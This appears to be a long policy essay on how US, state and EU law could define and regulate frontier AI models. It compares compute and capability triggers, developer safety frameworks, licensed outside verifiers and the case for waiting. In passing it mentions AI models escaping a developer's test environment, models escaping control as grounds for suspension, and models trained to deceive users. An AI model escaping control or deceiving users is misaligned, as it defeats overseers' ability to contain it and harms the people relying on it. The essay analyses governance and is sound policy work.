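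*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) argued that evaluation methods and a supply of certified assessors would take years to build, and that displacing state laws first could leave a gap with neither state nor federal rules in operation. The July bill narrows that gap by setting a fixed date for the framework duty, but leaves it open for outside assessment, which states could no longer require and the federal government might not have started.

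### Emergency orders

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release, which would matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach. The restriction would still apply after the model was modified and, unless the order provided otherwise, would also apply to new models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

Before issuing a 45-day provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. The Secretary can renew a 90-day final order by making a new finding. Without a renewal, the two orders together last at most 135 days, so the Secretary would have to renew the final order at least once to hold a model back while the agency spent 180 days writing a rule about it.

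Here a late decision by the Secretary does have a consequence, and it favours the developer. Within ten days of receiving a provisional order, the developer may ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary may issue a final order only after that decision and only while the provisional order is still in force. If the developer applies on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, five days remain to issue the final order. If the Secretary decides on day 46, the provisional order has already lapsed, and the Secretary can't issue another unless the facts have materially changed.

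Developers need some protection of this kind, because no court could normally review a provisional order until a final one followed. But the Secretary would run these hearings with the advice of the same new office. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so if an order lapsed because the department was slow, no other federal power could replace it on that ground.

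### The bill's progress to December 2026

The bill started with support from both parties, and LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Experts who had disliked the June draft liked this version better. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, had said that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. King quotes the institute's Charlie Bullock calling the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

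In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be eligible for a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Lau and colleagues give the new margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill on 19 November. The new version would set a federal floor, so more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still unpublished on 29 November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

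The reported changes include neither money for the Under Secretary's office nor a consequence for missing a deadline. The floor would still reduce the effect of a late rule, because a state with stronger requirements could keep enforcing them during the delay. Much would depend on who decides which law is more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. A court might compare only the text of a state's detailed audit rule and the federal audit duty, and find the federal one stronger even though no auditor had yet been licensed to carry it out.

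On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. A rewrite without Republican support may therefore be less likely to become law, although it may pass the House more easily.

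### The EU's version

The EU's AI Act makes capability the legal test and uses compute as evidence of it. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" model if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities.

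Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but the model stays in the class unless the developer persuades the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the factors it must consider, including benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of business users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

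Articles 53 and 54 cover general-purpose models more widely. They require technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and they make developers outside the EU appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds four duties for the systemic-risk class:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
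- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

In the EU AI Act, the legislature wrote the duties as broad principles and left the detail to a code of practice. If the code is unfinished or inadequate, Article 56 allows the Commission to write common rules itself, a fallback that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Because the Commission is not required to act, this fallback is weaker than a default rule that takes effect automatically.

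The EU's definition also keeps pace with the technology, because which models count as "the most advanced" changes with each release. But it compares a model with its competitors and doesn't name a particular danger. As newer models overtake an older one, its developer could argue that it no longer belongs in the class, even if it could still help someone build a weapon. The Act also has only one top class, so the developer of a model trained with just over 10^25 operations has the same four duties as the developer of a model at OpenAI's Critical level. The second developer can infer only from the word "systemic" that it has more to do.

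### A bill that would leave the definition to Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, gives the regulator less freedom than either law. The Department of Energy would set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. Developers that deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

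The bill would have the department test systems first and, within 360 days of enactment, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on what it learned. It does not ask the department to write safeguards for dangerous models. The department could also propose a new definition of the systems covered, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

The advantage is that legislators would see test results before deciding on permanent duties, and an agency could not extend its own reach. But if the department found a dangerous system trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have to persuade Congress to change the definition so that the programme covered it, and then persuade Congress again to pass the safeguards.

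## The case for tiers set by developers and checked by outsiders

Companies can change their own tiers much faster than Congress can change a definition. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. It did not have to publish a proposal, wait for comments or win a vote.

OpenAI's cybersecurity grades show that a new duty can become necessary within months. OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. It warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and graded it Critical on 1 September. If an agency had started writing rules for High models on 5 February and taken 180 days, it would have finished on 4 August, three days before OpenAI's warning about Astra.

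Supporters of this view want the law to hold each developer to the tiers it has written. A single self-executing duty to publish a framework and follow it would be enough, with no need to wait for an agency to write rules. Outsiders would then check the developer's work.

Developers also know things about their models that a regulator cannot easily find out. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that regulators can buy a car and crash it, and that a patent discloses how an invention works. But frontier models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and developers keep their methods secret. An outsider can send test prompts to a chatbot but can't tell how often real users send similar ones, which filters affect the answers, or whether the developer has changed the model since the test.

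This is a good reason to have developers define and measure dangerous abilities, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how much danger the public should accept. Hadfield calls their freedom to decide this a "democratic deficit".

### What the companies' tiers contain

METR compared the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Most covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind calls its tiers critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR compared, has separate sets of levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

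The table gives biological thresholds from three of the frameworks as they stood in that comparison. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Tier | What the model can do | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Secure the model during development and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
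| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a threat with no human help | Have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a CBRN weapon | Put a set of stricter safeguards in place (ASL-3) and reassess the model before deploying it |
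| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Protect the weights and review the case for the model's safety before release |

Anthropic's current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. The February policy also provides for risk reports and sets terms for outsiders to review them.

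OpenAI and Google DeepMind both compare a model with a fixed point in the past, so the baseline does not rise with every release. Under its framework, Meta instead considers whether its AI would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own did not meet that test.

The same word can also mean different things at different companies. Microsoft's framework rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known CBRN weapon. Under OpenAI's definitions, that ability alone would make a model High. A law that attached a duty to the word "Critical" would therefore apply to Microsoft at a lower level of danger than to OpenAI. It would also give every company a reason to rename its tiers.

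Nearly all of these definitions depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", and the required safeguards on words such as "sufficiently". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science of assessing these risks is still young. That may be right, but such thresholds leave the company to judge whether its model has reached a tier and whether its safeguards are adequate.

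### How laws make the tiers binding

California's SB 53 turns these documents into legal obligations. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so tiers are optional. The statute does not set the level of any threshold or list the safeguards that go with it.

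The delay almost disappears when a developer writes the tier itself. Once the developer adds a stricter tier to its published framework, California's attorney general can sue the developer for failing to comply with it. No agency has to write a rule first, and the law can cover a hazard that legislators had never heard of, as long as the developer has thought of it.

The weakness is that the law punishes developers for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. The attorney general can check a company's commitment to a named level of security against a named kind of attacker, but has little to check when a company promises only "appropriate" controls.

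New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies as its main difference from the other two laws. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes them as annual compliance audits beginning in 2028. A compliance auditor could catch a developer that ignored its own framework but could not fail one for having a weak framework. Connecticut has gone less far, protecting whistleblowers and setting rules for internal channels for reporting risks.

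Under Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a developer that signs the code must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. It must define them by capability, though it may add other measures such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

That last condition makes developers plan a step ahead. OpenAI has signed the code, and its published framework has no tier above Critical. Now that Astra has reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI seems to need a higher cyber tier to comply with the measure, and some idea of what it would do if a model reached that tier. SB 53 contains no such requirement, so a developer in California could let its models pass the top of its scale without extending it.

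### What outsiders check, and who licenses and pays them

An outside body can check whether a developer followed its framework, or it can judge whether the framework is adequate. Only judging adequacy addresses weak promises, and it takes far more skill. Illinois requires the compliance check, and the FRONTIER Act would require both for the largest developers.

California has also moved towards having outsiders judge whether developers' frameworks are adequate. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes two newer state laws. SB 813 sets 1 January 2028 as the date for a state agency to designate independent verification organizations, which will assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 has the same agency set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits the law covers. The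 attorney general could enforce a developer's framework from the first day, but the state needs years to arrange for outsiders to judge it.

Hadfield's proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, goes furthest in handing the work to private bodies. In what she calls a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome that developers must achieve. For biological weapons, the outcome might be that a model makes a non-state group no more likely to build one than it would be with existing non-AI tools. The government licenses competing private regulators, and each works out its own tests and technical requirements for achieving the outcome. Each developer chooses a regulator, pays it and follows its requirements.

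A developer in good standing with a licensed private regulator is in good standing with the government, and a developer without a licensed regulator faces penalties. The government supervises the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences. Hadfield wants several regulators partly to make that threat believable, since a government would hesitate to close the only one. Competition should also attract investment in better tests, which a public agency on a fixed budget might never develop.

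The closest existing model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve those rules. But FINRA has no competitors, and the commission does not judge it by outcomes, so its record is weak evidence of how a market of AI regulators would behave.

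Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, but sees some benefit in this because they will look for cheaper ways to achieve the same result. She answers that a regulator that fails to deliver the outcome the government sets loses its licence, and with it all its business. She also thinks public agencies are probably at least as easy to capture, since politicians need donations and officials often hope for jobs in the industry.

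How well this works depends on whether the government can detect failure in time. It can compare private regulators of self-driving cars by counting accidents. Catastrophic attacks with AI-designed weapons will probably be so rare that a lax regulator and a strict one would have identical records for years, and the first clear sign of failure might be an attack. The government would need some other test, such as giving each regulator a model with a hidden dangerous ability and checking whether the regulator finds it. Running that test would require much of the expertise that Hadfield hopes to find outside government.

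Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, praising it for licensing competing organizations without fixing one testing method in law. But Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. Under the bill as introduced, a verification organization could report that a developer's safeguards were inadequate, but the government couldn't use its main power over the model until a catastrophe was imminent.

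The three schemes below all let the developer pay the body that checks it. The last is Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026.

| Scheme | How a checker qualifies | What it judges | Who can act against a dangerous model or its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses it | Whether safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
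| Regulatory markets | A government licenses it and can revoke the licence | Whether the developer meets the requirements it has designed to achieve the government's outcome | The private regulator can withdraw good standing, and the government then imposes penalties |
| Anthropic's draft | It registers with the Commerce Department and certifies itself | The developer's models and practices | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

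*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the developers. These reports would not remove a conflict of interest, but Congress could learn of one before it caused a scandal. Having the regulator assign an auditor to each developer would be a stronger remedy, but it would sacrifice the competition that Hadfield relies on.

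### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published the draft on 16 October, after Anthropic had circulated it privately in Congress. The draft drew on the company's "Advanced AI Framework" of June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. It would therefore cover a developer of such models that spent enough on research but had no sales, which the FRONTIER Act would leave out of its upper tiers.

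The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an evaluator finding an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend it.

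The judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. According to Quartz (2026), the June framework had listed a fourth danger, AI that speeds up AI development. The draft also covers that danger, but does not make it grounds for stopping a model.

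The figures are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, so the main difference is who decides. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model before any court review, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh an order's harm to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model unrestricted.

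A court offers real protection against an administration that wants to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic had reason to consider that risk. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that US export controls halted access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 June until 1 July. But a judge who does not have to defer to the experts must learn the science from two opposing sides, one of which built the model. Although judges can act quickly in emergencies, the department would still need time to prepare evidence that could withstand the developer's reply.

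Critics disliked the rules on evaluators at least as much. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without licensing standards, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. He had also called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. His prediction seems sound for this draft, because Hadfield relies solely on the threat of losing a licence to deter private regulators from being lenient, and Anthropic's draft kept the private market without that threat.

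The draft does avoid one delay. It requires no licences, so evaluators could start as soon as they had registered, whereas the FRONTIER Act's verification organizations would have to wait for rules and then for approval. However, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, and the draft would override many state laws on frontier AI. If the evaluations turned out to be worthless, Congress would have to act again. A provisional licence that lapsed unless the evaluator met standards written afterwards would allow the same early start without making the low standard permanent.

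Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, including in its provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for legislation, including outside evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum. Both provisions address the main complaints about the October draft. Companies that met the new requirements would still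 be liable for harm under ordinary tort law.

### When a developer moves its own line

The main objection to this approach is that a company can loosen a framework as quickly as it can tighten one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and reassessing the model. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

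One of the company's reasons was that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic also decided to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The reasoning is that if one careful company stops while its competitors continue, less careful people will still build the dangerous models. Amodei made a similar argument about countries in November, when he wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

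The competition argument is serious, but it undermines the case for relying on voluntary tiers. A pledge to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the developer's business, usually because of competitors. Hashim's complaint about the October draft, that Anthropic's business interests had won out over its stated concern for safety, applies equally to a pledge that the company withdrew as competition increased. The ambiguity of the thresholds is also a weak defence, because if a developer cannot tell whether its model has crossed a dangerous line, the cautious response is to apply the safeguards earlier.

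SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change and did not prevent it. The law lets a developer modify its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Journalists and rival companies can then criticise the change, and in Anthropic's case the public could compare the two texts. But the law does not let the attorney general make a developer keep the old version.

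A statute could let a developer tighten its framework at once but require an independent body's approval before the developer loosens it. This would probably have slowed Anthropic down in February. It might also encourage developers to start with the weakest framework they could defend, since anything they added would be hard to withdraw. To prevent that, the legislature or an agency would have to set a minimum, which would bring back some of the delay this approach is supposed to avoid.

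In his latest proposal, Amodei accepts that competitors have to face the same limit. He would let the government block a model that passed certain levels of capability without a matching improvement in its safeguards. According to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), he prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards developers directly for making models safer. The proposal would hold every developer to something close to the pledge that Anthropic gave up. Some critics think even this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

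Anthropic has taken some of these steps on its own. It delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei also wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

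## The case against capability triggers, and for waiting

Amodei's proposal depends on classifying models by capability. Some sceptics think the law should instead classify companies or the ways people use AI. Others think any rule written now will probably be bad and hard to remove. These objections are independent, since someone could want strict duties on AI companies tomorrow but think capability is a poor trigger, or accept capability tiers in principle but want to wait several years before putting them into law.

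### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes placing duties on large AI developers. It starts with an example of compute thresholds failing. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, even though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Such models also perform better with more computing power while answering, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

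Danger can also depend on scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and to other models. A developer might have a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass a safety test alone, but the two could be dangerous together. Other risks come from the developer's conduct. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. The Hugging Face breach supports this part of the argument, because the damage depended both on what the model could do and on how well OpenAI had isolated its test.

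Ball and Ramakrishnan would also object to triggers based on measured capability instead of compute. Researchers still disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. And if finding a dangerous property brought new duties, developers would have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should for now help the public find out what models can do, so its coverage should not depend on that already being known. In a note, they accept that a carefully drafted trigger might be reasonable for systems that clearly show highly dangerous abilities.

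Developers' incentive not to test for dangerous capabilities is a serious problem, but a law can reduce it by requiring every developer above a certain size or compute threshold to test, whatever the results. A developer could still test badly, though an outside tester might catch this.

The paper's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The FRONTIER Act's "large" tier uses the same sum, counted over three years, but also requires revenue. Covered companies might have to disclose major new capabilities they had found at regular intervals, and report big decisions in between. Nobody would then have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, says that question has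 already caused confusion under the EU's AI Act.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. US law regulates many financial institutions according to their size, partly because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one by one. A widely used AI system is more like a bank, since attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer has to keep monitoring it.

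The proposal specifies who is covered but not what they must do. The paper mentions options ranging from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants, and notes that its authors may disagree about the details.

### Small companies with dangerous models

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could handle this by treating companies under common control as a single company, as banking law does. An attempt would probably be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

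They are less confident about small companies. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a spending trigger would miss many of them, and they admit they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate regime if only a few smaller firms are involved, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They say strict limits on who may possess powerful models might also be necessary, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt these limits would work without close international cooperation.

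Spending thresholds can already miss capable models. The final version of SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for DeepSeek-R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. That figure understates the company's spending because it leaves out earlier research and staff. But a company that distills a larger model, copying much of its ability into a small one, can spend far less than $1 billion and so owe nothing under the sample trigger, even if tests showed that its model could help someone make a weapon.

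In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado sees the same faults in compute thresholds but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that many models above a fixed threshold may pose no catastrophic risk, while distilled models that do pose one could fall below it. She wants Congress to have CAISI develop and regularly update a definition of frontier AI based on the capabilities that make these risks possible.

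A definition like this could cover the small company's dangerous model and exclude a large company's harmless one. But Maldonado doesn't explain how CAISI would measure the capabilities, or how it would find a dangerous model at a company that had no duty to test. She also wants the category to stay small and follow the frontier, so an older model could drop out while still dangerous, as it could under the EU's definition.

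Using both triggers seems better. Large spenders would have to test and report, and any company would have to add extra safeguards once there was good evidence that its model was dangerous. The government would need its own testers to find dangerous models at small companies.

### Regulating use

Use-based regulation governs what people do with AI and leaves its development mostly alone. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) says his default is to apply existing laws to AI within each industry. Agencies enforced such laws without needing a legal definition of a frontier model in two cases cited by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay for selling a "robot lawyer" that the company had never tested against the work of human lawyers. The federal employment regulator obtained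 a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup over software that rejected older job applicants.

These cases show that existing law can deal with deception and discrimination, but they are weak evidence that it can deal with a biological weapon, because a fine after the event would be of little use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute that regulating use is less burdensome. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users of AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs or services. Read broadly, it might have required an assessment from a company that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A narrower bill could avoid that result. A more basic objection is that users are often the wrong people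 to regulate. If a model has learned in training to deceive its users, they can't be expected to detect or fix the problem.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, offers a compromise. He argues that most of the danger comes from people's access to particular capabilities, and suggests that providers might check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive ones and watch for unusual use. He doesn't claim that this is obviously correct. These measures would help against misuse, but less against an agent that escapes from a developer's own test. Someone would also have to decide which capabilities were sensitive enough to require checks, so his proposal still needs a kind of capability tier.

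### The value of waiting

ICLE's argument for waiting, made in comments responding to a September 2025 White House request, applies to all of these triggers. A company with a bad product loses customers, but a bad rule stays in force until someone repeals it. If regulators are likely to learn more soon, keeping the choice open has value, which economists call option value. In the meantime, ICLE would have regulators enforce existing laws and collect evidence from real use.

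The argument can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Suppose regulators can adopt a rule now or wait a few years.

- p is the probability that the hazard is real and the rule fits it.
- K is the cost of a mistaken rule that repeal could not recover.
- H is the harm during the wait that a rule would have prevented, if the hazard is real.
- q is the probability that regulators learn enough during the wait to choose correctly.

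If they learn nothing, assume that they adopt the rule anyway. Then:

expected cost of acting now = (1 − p) × K

expected cost of waiting = p × H + (1 − q) × (1 − p) × K

Waiting is cheaper when:

p × H < q × (1 − p) × K

The figures below are made up, with costs in billions of dollars. In every row p is 20%, and each row after the first changes one other assumption.

| Case | K | q | H | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
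|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rule is hard to undo, harm is modest | 20 | 75% | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Bad rule is easy to undo | 2 | 75% | 10 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Little information arrives | 20 | 10% | 10 | 16 | 16.4 |
| Harm is catastrophic | 20 | 75% | 1,000 | 16 | 204 |

In the first case, waiting stays cheaper until the preventable harm exceeds $60 billion. In the last, acting now is cheaper even if the probability that the hazard is real and the rule fits is only about 1.5%. But H includes only harm that the rule would prevent. If the rule would stop 5% of a $1,000 billion catastrophe, H falls to $50 billion and waiting is cheaper again. People who favour early rules therefore need to show both that the danger is large and that the rules would work.

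Waiting is defensible mainly if any harm done in the meantime is limited and reversible. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that insurance and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the damage afterwards, which is impossible after an existential catastrophe. Even a smaller mistake may be permanent, since a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies.

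ICLE cites a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, but that paper is about preserving the environment. The irreversible act in that case is development, so option value is a reason to delay building on wild land. With AI, both a rule and a release may be hard to reverse, and the theory alone doesn't settle which to delay. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Dean Ball raised a broader worry about permanence, that early regulation could lock society into a "suboptimal dynamic".

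The argument for waiting also assumes that regulators will learn something in the meantime. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, Ball argues that developers can only discover which safeguards work from large-scale use. This is a good reason not to ban releases outright, but it doesn't count against requiring companies to report incidents and test results, which would speed up the learning. ICLE dismisses safety protocols, disclosures and audits as having little correlation with safety, although they are among the few ways a regulator could learn about a dangerous model before its release.

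ICLE cites commercial human spaceflight as its precedent. In 2004, Congress largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of people on board unless a serious incident occurred. The FAA kept its power to license launches and protect the public on the ground, and operators had to get passengers' written consent. People harmed by a frontier model may never have agreed to any risk, so the closest equivalent for AI would protect outsiders first and leave informed customers more freedom.

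Finally, waiting helps only if regulators are prepared when it ends. Winter and Bullock agree that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, but want them to spend almost without limit on staff, testing and information. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. ICLE also recommends that new AI rules expire or undergo regular review. That is sensible, but it weakens the case for waiting, because bad rules would be easier to undo.

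### One licensing body for every risk

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Ball responded in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* by rejecting both inaction and a licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. He doubted that a single body could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology. He also feared that the AI industry or its opponents would put political pressure on the agency, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over such a basic technology.

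The objection about range is strong against an agency that must judge everything a model might do, such as the one in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, but weaker against a law limited to a few hazards. Maldonado notes that frontier laws generally concern mass casualties or billion-dollar damage and leave privacy and discrimination to other statutes. Separate specialist offices could also judge biological and cyber risks, although a developer might then need several approvals for one model.

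Events soon supported the concern about power. In June, the same month as the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said the arrangement amounted to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argued that a permanent American block would not work because the best Chinese models were only months behind and mostly open-weight.

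These events also weaken the case for Congress to wait. In the formula above, waiting means no new restrictions, but officials imposed restrictions anyway, with no published standard for a developer to meet. Delay may therefore bring some of the harms of a bad rule as well as the risk of having no rule.

Ball would instead have private organisations verify developers' safety claims, alongside federal transparency rules and government testing for national-security risks. Stout doubts this would avoid creating a powerful regulator. Verifiers would need licences, access to companies' systems and the power to withdraw certification. He also compares their conflict of interest to that of credit-rating agencies.

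## Whether capability can be measured well enough to trigger a legal duty

A verifier can judge a model only as well as the available tests allow. If a test result is to trigger a legal duty, two honest assessors working separately should reach the same result, and that result must survive a challenge in court. US federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence may ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. They usually give a regulator more latitude on technical findings, but the regulator must still explain why the test supports its decision.

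### One model, three results

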